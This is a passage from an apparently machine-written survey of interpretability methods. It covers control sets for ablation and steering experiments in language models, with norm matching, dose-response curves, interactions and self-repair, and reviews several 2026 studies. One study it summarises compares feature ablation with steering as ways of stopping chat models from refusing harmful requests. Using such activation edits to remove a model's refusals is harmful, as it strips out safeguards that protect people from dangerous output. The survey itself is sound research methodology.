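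$$\text{sd}(\cos) \approx \frac{\text{rms}_i\,(\delta_i^\top \hat{v})}{\text{rms}_i\,\|\delta_i\|}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, $\hat{v}$ is the real direction scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem.

Luo and colleagues say that the overlap limits what we can conclude from a failed randomisation test, but doesn't make the test invalid. They recommend publishing the cosines alongside the result, since computing them takes no further runs of the model.

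### A steering study with three controls

Raj compared steering with three controls across a wider range of cases. He steered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. He first chose the layer and strength for each behaviour on separate data, limiting how much steering could lower the model's scores on three general benchmarks. This gave 109 settings to test. He measured the probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, out of two options, so a gain is a change in the intended direction.

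The real directions gained 0.124 on average, or about 12 percentage points. The controls' average gain stayed between −0.011 and 0.014 for every model and control type.

That comparison sounds decisive, but much of it follows from symmetry. A random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and so is a label-shuffled one. Their average effect would be close to zero even if each of them had a large effect. The spread is more informative. Raj drew 20 control directions of each type for every setting and checked whether the real direction beat their 97.5th percentile. Adding up his results for the four models gives these totals:

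| Control | Settings in which the real direction beat the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|
| Random, same edit norm | 105 of 109 |
| Random, same disruption on unrelated prompts | 92 of 109 |
| Label-shuffled, same edit norm | 79 of 109 |

The real directions still beat the controls most of the time, and the ordering fits the calculations above. Label-shuffling was the hardest test, especially in Llama 3.1, where only 17 of 32 settings passed. These counts are rough because, with 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile is close to the strongest control, and Raj treats them as descriptive.

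### Features with similar activations

For a single SAE feature, the natural control is another feature from the same SAE with a similar activation. If the two features' decoder directions have equal lengths, ablating either feature gives an edit of about the same norm.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used this control on single-token features, which are active for one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". They ablated each feature where it was active and measured the change in the logit of its word. The controls were random features whose average activation when active was within a factor of two of the single-token feature's. Ablating the single-token features lowered their word's logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE.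 In Gemma-2-2B, the difference held even for the quarter of features with the weakest activations, so activation strength alone doesn't explain the effect.

Effects that are significant across layers can still be small. In six of the seven combinations, the median drop in the logit was between 0.002 and 0.03, which would rarely change an answer. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where the median drop was 0.37.

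The controls had almost no effect, with a median drop of at most 0.0012. That may be partly because of how Cho and colleagues matched them. They measured each control at the positions where the single-token feature was active. A feature with a similar average activation elsewhere may be inactive at those positions, which makes the edit norm zero. To be sure that two edits are the same size, researchers have to compare their norms at the positions they edit.

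Cho and colleagues also tried a stricter control. They compared the single-token features with other features whose decoder directions were as close as possible to the word's embedding, the vector the model first uses to represent it. The single-token features still had significantly larger effects in eight of nine layers tested. But in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features. Much of the effect in that layer seems to occur when any feature that points roughly towards the word is ablated. The matching was also loose, because few other features point as closely towards the word's embedding as the single-token features do.

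A control can match too many properties. If we compared A only with features that have the same activation *and* the same dot product with $u$, their direct effects on the margin would be identical to A's, and we would conclude that A was not unusual. A control should match the property we want to rule out as an explanation, such as edit norm, and let the property we think matters vary.

### Dose-response curves

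The result of comparing two steering directions at a single strength can depend on the strength chosen. Suppose steering along P repairs an error at a norm of at least 6, while steering along a control direction requires at least 12. Neither works at norm 5 and both work at norm 15, so P looks no better than the control at either strength. Only a test at a strength between 6 and 12 would show the difference.

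A *dose-response curve* avoids this by repeating the edit at many strengths and plotting the margin against the edit norm. In the toy error, the curve for removing A rises in a straight line from −2 to 0 as the edit norm grows from 0 to 4. Curves from real models bend. Lee and Heimersheim found that the disruption to GPT-2's output typically stayed low for short edits and then rose more or less steadily. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports similar plateaus around activations the model produced, but not around artificial ones assembled from SAE features. The curve's shape can therefore depend on the starting point as well as the edit's direction.

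A stronger intervention doesn't always have a larger effect. When Wu, Zhao and Chen increased the strength of their steering, the effect on the target concept peaked at low to intermediate strengths, then fell as the model's output deteriorated. Researchers who tested only a high strength could conclude that the steering direction has little effect.

For an error, the most useful measurements from the curve are its initial slope, the norm at which the answer first becomes correct, and the norm at which unrelated answers begin to change. A repair is more convincing if it occurs at a norm well below those at which the control directions start to repair the same error and unrelated answers begin to change. It also helps to mark the range of edits that natural changes in activation would produce, since a repair far outside that range is weak evidence that the feature's normal activity caused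 the error.

### Matching and adjustment answer different questions

Researchers who have already run edits of different sizes often try to correct for size afterwards. The simplest way is to divide each effect by the edit norm. *Regression adjustment*, which also features in research on multiple-choice errors, is more flexible. It fits an equation such as

$$\text{effect} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\|\Delta\| + \beta_2\,g$$

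where $g$ is 1 for a candidate feature and 0 for a control. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is then the estimated difference between a candidate and a control with the same edit norm.

This estimate is reliable only if the assumed relationship between size and effect is correct. Suppose every edit has an effect equal to the square of its norm, whichever feature it changes. The candidate edits have norm 4 and the control edits norm 1, so their effects are 16 and 1. Dividing by the norm gives 4 and 1, so the candidates still look four times as strong. If we shrink the candidate edits to norm 1 and run the model again, both effects are 1. Size caused the whole difference, but dividing by the norm didn't remove it because the effect isn't proportional to the norm. Regression on the original results couldn't separate the effect of size from the effect of the feature either, because no control edit is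 as large as a candidate edit.

The clearest comparison of the two approaches comes from models of brain signals. In the preprint *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) studied two models trained on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings and one image model that received the recordings as pictures. They removed the alpha band (brain rhythms at 8–12 Hz) and measured how much this changed how often SAE features were active. As a control, they removed an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz. These edits change the model's input rather than its residual stream, but they raise the same problem of size. EEG signals are stronger at low frequencies, so removing the alpha band changed the signal about three to eight times as much as removing the control band.

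| Comparison | Average ratio of alpha effect to control effect | Cases with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bands removed completely | 7.33 | 27 of 27 |
| Larger edit weakened until both changed the signal equally | 1.42 | 19 of 27 |
| Complete removal, effects divided by the change in the signal | 1.32 | 17 of 27 |
| Complete removal, effects divided by the energy removed | 0.28 | 0 of 27 |

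Matching the edits in size removed most of the apparent preference for alpha. The remaining preference varied between models, with an average ratio of 1.81 for one of the EEG models and 1.02 for the image model. It was also measured using only one control band and test data from 21 people.

The two divisions give opposite answers. Energy grows with the square of the signal, so removing the alpha band took out 12 to 57 times as much energy as removing the control band, and dividing by energy therefore makes alpha look weak. The results don't show which divisor is correct. Matching the edits in size also requires choosing a measure, but the researcher then observes how the model responds to edits that are equal on that measure, and doesn't have to assume how the effect grows with size.

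Matching edits by size has a drawback, because it changes the edits. Cao and colleagues typically had to weaken the alpha edit to between 12% and 36% of its full strength, so their ratio of 1.42 describes a partial reduction of the alpha band. Similarly, suppose ablating a feature repairs a model's wrong answer with an edit of norm 4, while ablating the control features gives edits of norm 1. Shrinking the first edit to norm 1 may mean it no longer repairs the answer. Enlarging the control edits to norm 4 keeps the repair, but may push the control features far beyond their normal activations. Where possible, it's better to find controls whose ordinary ablation already has a similar norm.

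One reason not to adjust for size is that a feature's activation is part of what it does. Correcting for A's edit norm therefore removes part of A's measured contribution to the error, but we need the correction to test whether A's direction matters more than other directions. A study of errors should report both the raw effect and a size-matched comparison.

### Equal norms in different places

A comparison of two interventions can be unfair even when their edit norms match exactly. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared two ways of stopping chat models from refusing harmful requests. One method ablated refusal-linked SAE features at a single layer, and the other steered along one refusal direction at every layer. They measured the share of requests that the model answered both harmfully and coherently.

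A comparison of feature ablation with steering matched the two methods in two ways. Matching on effect means choosing strengths at which both methods produce the same change in behaviour, then comparing their side effects. In Gemma-2-9B, feature ablation did about as well as steering on knowledge and mathematics tests when the effect was moderate, but worse when it was stronger. Matching on edit norm means fixing the size of the edit, then comparing the changes in behaviour. Feature ablation seemed clearly better when matched this way, with a success rate up to 10 percentage points higher.

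But steering had spread its total norm over every layer, while the ablations had concentrated theirs in one. When Luo and colleagues restricted steering to the same layer and kept the norms equal, the result reversed, and the ablations did worse by 3 to 29 percentage points. They also did worse, though by less, when steering had to stay within the subspace spanned by the ablated features. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, the ablations did much better than steering spread over every layer, but Luo and colleagues didn't run the single-layer comparison on those models, so we don't know whether the ablations would still do better.

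## How should the set of components changed together be controlled?

Luo and colleagues compared two ways of stopping refusals. The two differed in *composition*, the set of components, layers, token positions and donor examples that an intervention changes together. A control set also has to resemble the tested set in composition, or that difference might explain the result.

| Property of the set | What can go wrong if two sets differ in it |
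|---|---|
| Number of components | Changing more components usually disrupts the model more |
| Layers | A change in an early layer passes through more later layers |
| Token positions | Later tokens can attend to every edited position, so an edit at 50 tokens may do far more than an edit at one |
| Activation frequency | Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, while a feature that is active on almost every prompt may be necessary for any answer |
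| Sign of effect | Components that push the margin in opposite directions can cancel |
| Donor examples | Patches from different donors can move the margin by different amounts, or in opposite directions |

If we picked only control components that lower the margin, as the suspected ones do, we would be matching the controls on part of what we want to test. It's better to record whether each component raises or lowers the margin and ablate the two groups separately.

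### Equal counts, unequal edits

Matching the number of components is easy, but it doesn't fix the size of the edit, because edits add as vectors. Edits of norm 3 and 4 combine to 7, 5 or 1, depending on whether they are aligned, at right angles or opposed. For any number of edits $\delta_i$ at one token,

$$\Big\|\sum_i \delta_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \delta_i^\top \delta_j$$

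The second sum has a term for every pair of edits, so even slight similarities matter in a large set. Fifty orthogonal edits of norm 1 combine to a norm of about 7.1, but if each pair has a cosine of 0.1, the combined norm is about 17.2. Features that a researcher selected because they all relate to "Sydney" probably point in more similar directions than fifty random features, so a control set with the same number of features would tend to produce a smaller edit.

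### Effects that don't add up

The effects of the components may not add up either. Let $E(S)$ be the rise in the margin when we ablate every component in the set $S$. The *interaction* of two components is their joint effect minus the two single effects:

$$I(A,B) = E(\{A,B\}) - E(\{A\}) - E(\{B\})$$

In the toy error, removing A raises the margin by 2, removing B raises it by 1 and removing both raises it by 3, so the interaction is zero. Other arrangements of two components can produce the same margin of −2 and respond very differently:

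| How the components are related | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, as in the toy error | +2 | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| Redundant: either is enough, as in the saturation example | 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| The error requires both | +3 | +3 | +3 | −3 |
| The second is a backup, active only when the first is gone | +0.8 | 0 | +2 | +1.2 |
| Opposed: one lowers the margin by 2, the other raises it by 2 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

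Single ablations understate the pair's joint effect when the interaction is positive. If it is negative, adding up the single effects counts the same damage twice. In the last row, the joint ablation has no effect and the interaction is zero, but only because the two components have large effects that cancel.

The backup is a case of *self-repair*, in which other components compensate for one that has been removed. Researchers at DeepMind named it the Hydra effect in 2023. In the table it looks much like redundancy, but redundant components are both active in the original run, whereas a backup changes its output in response to the ablation. We can measure self-repair by removing the first component twice, once letting the later components respond and once holding their outputs at the original values. Here the margin would rise by 0.8 in the first run and by 2 in the second, so self-repair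 accounts for 1.2. The second run is artificial, but it distinguishes a component that contributed little from one whose removal was compensated for.

Whether two components interact also depends on the outcome measured. If the toy margin were −2.5, removing A would give −0.5, removing B would give −1.5, and removing both would give +0.5. Only the joint ablation repairs the answer, so counting repairs gives an interaction of 1, even though the two effects on the margin simply add. A claim that two components work together to cause an error should therefore be based on the margin, because a threshold can make separate effects look like an interaction.

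The compute needed to test every pair grows quickly with the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and testing pairs doesn't reveal interactions among three features.

### Heads that oppose each other

Some errors seem to involve opposing components. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answer questions about images. The questions were about things missing from the image, such as the colour of an umbrella in a picture without one. The models often answered as if the object were there, which the study calls a hallucination.

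To find the heads responsible, they ran each model on the same image with a neutral question and with a misleading one, then patched one head's output from the neutral run into the misleading run. If the patch reduced the model's preference for the hallucinated answer, the head's original output was driving the hallucination. If the patch increased that preference, the head was resisting it. They averaged each head's score over 256 examples. The driving scores added up to about 1.5 times the resisting scores, but the resisting scores were more concentrated. The top five resisting heads made up 27% of the resisting total, while the top five driving heads made up 14% of the driving total.

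They then set groups of heads to zero while the models wrote full answers to 500 new questions. Removing driving heads lowered the hallucination rate in every model, by about 5 to 26 percentage points on questions about objects, and removing resisting heads raised it. When they removed 30 heads of each kind together, the rate was between those two results, and often close to or above its original level. A researcher who had ranked heads by absolute score and removed the top 60 might have concluded that none of them had much to do with hallucination.

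The resisting heads could cancel a group with a larger total score because the joint ablation used equal numbers of heads from each group, and the resisting scores are concentrated in fewer heads. The top 30 resisting heads therefore make up a larger share of their group's total. We can't calculate the interaction from these results, since most of the separate ablations appear to have used larger sets than the joint one.

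Jiang and colleagues found that removing an equal number of random heads left the hallucination rate nearly unchanged. But they drew those heads from every layer, while the driving and resisting heads are concentrated in the middle and later layers, so the control doesn't account for layer. Comparing the driving heads with the resisting heads gives stronger evidence, because the two groups occupy similar layers and have opposite effects. However, the hallucination rate counts only answers that follow the false premise, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors were corrected.

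### Fifteen features and hardly any failures

Conversely, a model can lose a set of components that each contribute to an answer and still give the same answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports such a case in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives an object. A sparse autoencoder produced features that responded strongly to particular names. Ablating one feature lowered the preference for the correct name by about 0.7 logits, an effect consistent with the name it responded to. When fifteen were ablated at once, the model still answered correctly on 98% of the prompts. Munigety concludes that the features are causal but not necessary.

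Redundancy or self-repair could explain this, but a simpler possibility is that few of the fifteen features were active on any one prompt. The correct name started with an average lead of 3.73 logits. Fifteen effects of 0.7 would add up to 10.5, enough to overturn that lead, but only if all fifteen features were active on the same prompt. That is unlikely for features that each respond to a particular name. On a typical prompt, only one or two may be active, and an effect of 0.7 or 1.4 would not change the answer. Studies should report how many features were active at the edited position as well as how many were in the set, because the combined effect depends on the active ones.

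Much of the relevant information may also lie outside the set. The fifteen features explained 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole autoencoder. The features that distinguished most sharply between names tended to have smaller causal effects (correlation −0.56), so choosing a set by selectivity may leave out more influential features. The answers studied here were correct, but a wrong answer can be just as robust.

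### Building a norm-matched set

Even if a set of components passes a test against random sets with the same number of components, its edit may have been larger than theirs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, a study of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They ran five open models on four sets of questions, with and without written reasoning, and recorded which SAE features were active at the answer position in each run. In the run without written reasoning, they then ablated the features that had been active in both runs and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

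Their control is a random set of features with the same combined edit norm:

1. Add up everything the shared features write to the residual stream, and record the length of the sum.
2. Take the features that were active in the direct run but not shared, and put them in random order.
3. Add them to the control set one at a time, recomputing the length of the combined vector after each addition.
4. Stop when the length is within a chosen tolerance of the target, then ablate the whole set.

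This avoids two of the problems above. Every control feature is active where the edit takes place, and because step 3 measures the combined vector, it takes account of similar or opposing directions. These are the average drops in probability on one of the question sets, OpenbookQA:

| Model | Shared features | Random features, same count | Random features, same norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
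| Gemma-2-9B | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Wang and colleagues describe the controls' effects as close to zero, but this understates them in Llama, where they reached half the effect of the shared features on one question set and roughly half on two of the other three. The gap between the controls and the shared features is much wider in the other models.

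It isn't clear that the norms always matched, though. On these questions Llama had an average of 12.7 shared features and only 5.6 others in the direct run, too few to match the count, let alone to choose at random among sets of equal norm. The shared features also had nearly the same effect as an equal number of the most active features, so they may largely have been the most active ones. If so, the other features would be weak, and even all of them together might fall short of the target norm. The description of the algorithm doesn't specify the tolerance, or what to do when no set falls within it. A study that uses this control should report the norms it achieved and discard the cases in which matching failed.

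Wang and colleagues also checked activation frequency, because some of the shared features might be active on every multiple-choice question, whatever its topic. They left out features that belonged to the shared set on more than 90% of questions and ablated the rest. According to the paper's text, 87% of the effect remained on average, but the values in the accompanying table average 82%. The result also varied by model. The whole effect remained in the two Qwen models, while 30% remained in Llama on LogiQA, a set of logic questions.

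For Gemma-2-9B on LogiQA, ablating the ubiquitous features alone lowered the answer's probability by 0.39, ablating the others lowered it by 0.20, and ablating both lowered it by 0.41. The interaction is 0.41 − (0.39 + 0.20) = −0.18, so the two groups' effects overlap. Removing the ubiquitous features did almost as much damage as removing the whole set, so it is hard to attribute that damage to features specific to the question.

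### Four families of controls

No single control set can rule out every alternative explanation, so it helps to run several kinds. Zhou (2026) used four kinds in *FearCaut-Qwen* to study Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes images and text. The model graded photographs of buildings taken after earthquakes as green, yellow or red, and gave a red grade to only 10 of 37 unsafe buildings.

Fear makes people more cautious, so Zhou looked for neurons related to fear, using emotional photographs and screening out those that showed damaged buildings. Setting the 256 selected neurons to zero caused the model to miss nine more of the 70 frightening scenes in a held-out set, with almost no change for other emotions. The control families each test a different explanation for that drop:

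| Control family | What it holds fixed | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | The number of neurons | Removing any 256 neurons would have done this |
| Layer-matched neurons | The number in each layer | Removing any neurons at these depths would have done this |
| Activation-matched neurons | The layer, and the average size of the activation to within 10% where possible | Removing equally active neurons would have done this |
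| Shuffled labels | The whole selection procedure, run again on photographs with scrambled emotion labels | The procedure finds important neurons whatever the labels mean |

The last family is the most demanding because selection alone can produce impressive results. If we search hundreds of thousands of neurons for those that best separate two groups of pictures, we'll find some that separate them well even when the groups are arbitrary. We can correct for this by repeating the search with shuffled labels, but not by comparing the selected neurons with unselected ones.

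The third family controls less than it seems to, because matching neurons' activations doesn't guarantee equal edit norms.

None of the control sets matched the effect of the selected neurons, but there were only 20 draws in each family. If $N$ is the number of draws and $k$ is how many of them equal or beat the tested set, the usual estimate of the p-value (the probability of so large an effect if the tested set were just another control) is

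$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

With 20 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Zhou also pooled all 80 draws, which gives 1/81, or 0.012. However, the pooled figure mixes four comparisons of unequal difficulty, and the evidence against the shuffled-label explanation still comes from 20 draws.

Passing all four tests showed that the neurons matter for recognising frightening scenes, but not that they cause the building errors. Apparently they don't, since doubling their activations or setting them to zero each led the model to identify just one more unsafe building. Steering along a fear direction, which Zhou derived from the same photographs, raised the number from 10 to 28, while a random direction of the same norm added two. Both the neurons and the direction could be called the model's "fear circuit", but intervening on them gave different results. The steering also increased the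 number of buildings wrongly given red grades from zero to 10, so it made the model more likely to call any building unsafe without making it better at distinguishing unsafe buildings from safe ones.

### An ablation that removed the wrong thing

All of these controls depend on the code removing the component it names. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing program for ablating attention heads and found a previously unnoticed fault that kept it from doing so.

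In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The layer joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by an output matrix, which mixes the heads before the result goes into the residual stream. To remove a head, we have to set its 64 numbers to zero before the mixing. The faulty program zeroed 64 numbers afterwards, when each already contained contributions from all 12 heads.

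Suppose two heads produce one number each, 3 and 1, and the matrix turns these into their sum and difference, (4, 2). Removing the first head by setting its 3 to 0 before applying the matrix gives (1, −1). Setting the first number of the output to 0 instead gives (0, 2), which neither head would produce alone.

Huang compared the faulty and correct versions of the ablation on a copying task. The model saw four unrelated words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much each version lowered the log-probability of the correct word. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, close to zero, and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. An error like this produces no warning, because the faulty ablation still changes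 the model's output and yields a ranking. A short automatic test can catch it by checking that the intended 64 numbers are zero at the input to the matrix and that all the others are unchanged. Huang's code includes such a test.

The choice of outcome measure could also hide effects. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of a set of simple additions. Accuracy on the additions couldn't fall below zero, so no ablation could appear to do harm there. When accuracy is near 100%, a large loss of confidence may not lower it. Huang therefore used the log-probability, which averaged −0.83 in the copying task, or a typical probability of about 44% for the correct word. Accuracy is also zero on any set of questions chosen because the model gets them wrong, which is another reason to measure the margin when studying errors.

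Huang split the copying examples in half, chose the top five heads on one half and measured their effects on the other. This prevents a head from making the list because of quirks in the examples used to choose it. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical on the two halves, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974. Huang then drew 1,000 control sets of five heads at random, and another 1,000 with the same number of heads in each layer:

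| Heads | Average fall in log-probability on held-out examples | Range of the middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.412 | – |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 2,000 control sets reached 0.412, so the p-value is 0.001 for each comparison. A fall of that size lowers the typical probability from about 44% to 29%. Three of the top five heads are in the first layer, so each layer-matched control set included three other heads from that layer. These sets excluded all of the top five so that no tested head could serve as its own control.

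These results provide little evidence about how the heads' effects combine, because Huang never ablated five heads together. Each value is an average of five single-head effects, and each control set reuses effects from the original 144 runs. Drawing 1,000 control sets therefore takes almost no extra compute, but this method can't detect redundancy, self-repair or any other interaction. The controls also aren't matched on edit norm, so heads could rank higher simply because they write longer vectors.

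The evidence that the five heads are specific to copying is weak. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums, by about 0.27 on average, which leaves a difference of 0.139 between the two tasks. About 8% of random sets had a difference at least that large (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 examples per task and to reporting it whatever the outcome. In that run, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, however, the selected heads passed this test, with a difference of 0.492 and a p-value of 0.001.

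Four of GPT-2's top five heads are in the first two layers, where changes affect nearly everything the model computes afterwards, so general disruption plausibly explains much of their effect. But the additions are an awkward comparison, since the model couldn't do them even without the changes. An unrelated task that the model performs well would better test whether a set of components is specific to an error.

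### Searching for a set

Huang ranked heads by their individual effects and took the top five. If components interact, the best individual components may not form the best set. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) therefore scored whole sets of heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model with 384 heads. They used prompts with long runs of two symbols and measured the count effect, $\Delta$, which is how much the model's preference between two answer words changed when one symbol became more common than the other.

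Each set gets two scores. *Removal* measures how much of the count effect disappears when the set is ablated, and *recovery* measures how closely patching the set's average outputs from one symbol count into the other reproduces the effect:

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \text{change from patching}|}{|\Delta|}$$

For example, if the count effect is 2 and ablation reduces it to 0.5, removal is 0.75. If patching changes the preference by 1.6 in the expected direction, recovery is 0.8. Recovery also falls if the patch overshoots, so a set can't score well on recovery just by being disruptive.

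The search starts with a shortlist from direct attribution scores and cuts it to 48 heads by intervening on each head alone. It then builds the set one head at a time, each time adding the head that most improves the average of removal and recovery for the whole set. The final sets had between 1 and 12 heads, depending on the order of the symbols, and removed 66% to 92% of the count effect, compared with 2% to 7% for random sets matched by layer.

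For comparison, Li and colleagues also built sets of equal size from the heads with the strongest individual patching effects. The jointly chosen sets had average scores 0.01 to 0.08 higher, where a perfect score is 1. This gain is modest, particularly since the search optimised the same score and, in three of the four symbol orders, used the same prompts for selection and evaluation.

In a different task, the model read sixteen short reports and judged which of two states more of them supported. Ablating eight heads that Li and colleagues had chosen using only the symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads matched by size and layer. The heads' influence evidently extended beyond the prompts used to find them.

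A search that adds one component at a time, scored by the rise in the margin, could look for the components behind an error, but it can miss two redundant features because ablating either one alone may barely raise the margin. Both may fail the test of single interventions, and even if they pass, the search has no first step that leads to the pair. Searching in the other direction can find both if they are on the shortlist. We ablate the entire shortlist, check that this repairs the error, and then restore components one at a time for as long as the error stays repaired. Restoring either redundant feature brings the error back, so both stay in the set. The drawback is that the search starts with a very large edit, which may have changed the answer by disrupting the model in general. Each set along the way therefore needs its own controls, matched for norm and layer.

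## Do features that predict wrong answers cause them?

All of these controls require that we already suspect particular components. Researchers often find such components by looking for features that are more active when the model is wrong. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested how well this approach works. They gave multiple-choice questions from eight datasets to two small open models, the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3.

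The smaller model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, and the larger one 58.6%. More than 90% of each model's errors were confident, meaning that the model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 0.70. These confident errors occurred on 52.0% of prompts for the smaller model and 39.3% for the larger one.

### From predicting errors to a shortlist

Each question appeared in three prompt templates and four answer orders. The models answered with a letter alone, with reasoning first, or with a letter followed by reasoning. For each combination, Nourbakhsh and colleagues recorded SAE features at two layers per model and trained linear classifiers to tell wrong answers from correct ones. These are the average AUROCs on questions held back from training:

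| Where the features were active | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The question | 0.57 |
| The list of options | 0.66 |
| The last token of the prompt | 0.72 |
| The model's written reasoning | 0.74 |
| The text of the correct option | 0.75 |
| The text of the strongest wrong option | 0.69 |

The features carry some information about errors, though not a lot. At the last token, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to 0.87 on HaluEval, in which the model has to recognise a made-up answer.

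A classifier can also predict errors without detecting anything about how they arise. On FEVER, the AUROC rose to 0.91 when the classifier read the text of the correct option. FEVER's options are always "Supported", "Refuted" and "Not enough information", so that text reveals the correct label. If a model rarely chooses "Not enough information", for example, a classifier can learn that the model is usually wrong when that is the correct answer. This probably explains much of the high score.

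To remove features that merely track the layout or topic of a question, Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored each feature on how much its activation depended on four things: the letter of the correct answer, the prompt template, the order of the answers, and the question's text. For the letter and the template, the score is the share of the variation in activation that the category explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\bar{A}_c - \bar{A})^2}{\sum_i (A_i - \bar{A})^2}$$

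Here $A_i$ is the feature's activation on prompt $i$, $\bar{A}$ is the overall average, and $\bar{A}_c$ is the average over the $n_c$ prompts in category $c$. The letter score uses activations after subtracting the feature's average for each question and template. Suppose a feature has activation 4 when a question's correct answer appears under A, and 0 when it appears under B, C or D. Subtracting the average of 1 gives 3, −1, −1 and −1. The letter explains all of this variation, so $\eta^2 = 1$.

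They converted each of the four scores to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting, and rejected any feature whose highest percentile was above 0.80. Because this filter compares features with each other, 59% would fail in any one setting if the four scores were independent ($1 - 0.8^4$), however little the features depended on format. Failing therefore doesn't prove that a feature is an artifact.

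A feature can be an artifact and still cause errors. A model that favours option A will get some questions wrong because of the letter, and the feature responsible would probably fail the letter test. The filters help find causes that hold across formats, but they may discard the causes of errors that depend on format.

These filters, along with requirements on how often and how consistently a feature predicted errors, left 2,205 of 81,304 candidates, each of which is one feature in one SAE. Nourbakhsh and colleagues took the 300 with the strongest evidence and used direct logit attribution (DLA) to cut the list to 55. They kept features whose decoder directions pointed consistently towards the correct or the wrong letter, and some with large scores in both directions.

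Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a rough guide to how a feature in the question affects the answer, because such a feature can act only through later layers, which DLA ignores. The score for each of these features was its highest activation in the question multiplied by the alignment of its decoder direction with the answer letters.

The DLA step also complicates the comparison with random features. If the 55 features move the margin more than random ones, that could be because they predict errors or because DLA selected them for pointing towards answer letters. Features that pass the DLA step but don't predict errors would have been a useful second control.

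### What the edits did

Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited one feature at a time while the model answered with only a letter. They edited the feature at every token of the question, every token of the options, or only the last token of the prompt. For each feature in each setting, they used up to ten of the test prompts on which it was most active. They tried five edits on each prompt: setting the feature to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. As controls, they made the same edits to randomly chosen features that were active on the test prompts.

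| Outcome | Question and options: selected | Question and options: random | Last token: selected | Last token: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the margin shift | 0.187 | 0.146 | 0.154 | 0.237 |
| Wrong answers repaired, share of edits | 0.189% | 0.058% | 0.159% | 0.347% |
| Correct answers lost, share of edits | 0.158% | 0.089% | 0.723% | 0.462% |
| Feature–prompt pairs with a repair | 14 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
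| Feature–prompt pairs with a loss | 16 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

At the question and options, the selected features moved the margin by 0.041 more than the random ones did (95% interval 0.014 to 0.067). They also repaired wrong answers about three times as often, and the interval for the difference was 0.024 to 0.257 percentage points.

The selected features' threefold advantage over random ones is much smaller when repairs are counted by prompt instead of by edit. Each prompt got five edits, so it could count as up to five repairs. The selected features' 35 repairs came from only 14 pairs of a feature and a prompt, while the random features' 8 repairs came from 8 pairs. The published rates imply that at least one edit repaired the answer in about 0.38% of the initially wrong pairs for selected features and 0.29% for random ones. The selected features' repairs do seem more robust, since they tended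 to occur at several edit strengths, but the same edits also turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones.

With errors this confident, we should expect few repairs. If a wrong answer has a probability of at least 0.70, the correct one has at most 0.30, so the margin is −0.85 or lower ($-\ln(0.7/0.3)$). The average absolute shift was less than a quarter of that size. The signed shifts averaged +0.002 at the question and −0.005 at the options, so shifts towards and away from the correct answer almost cancelled.

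A stronger edit didn't reliably have a larger effect. Raising the selected features by four standard deviations instead of one increased the average shift from 0.164 to 0.268, but the shift grew at each step in only 51.8% of pairs. The direction of the effect was no more consistent across templates and answer orders than for random features. If a feature caused an error by a stable mechanism, rewording the prompt shouldn't change the direction of its effect.

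### What the size adjustment leaves open

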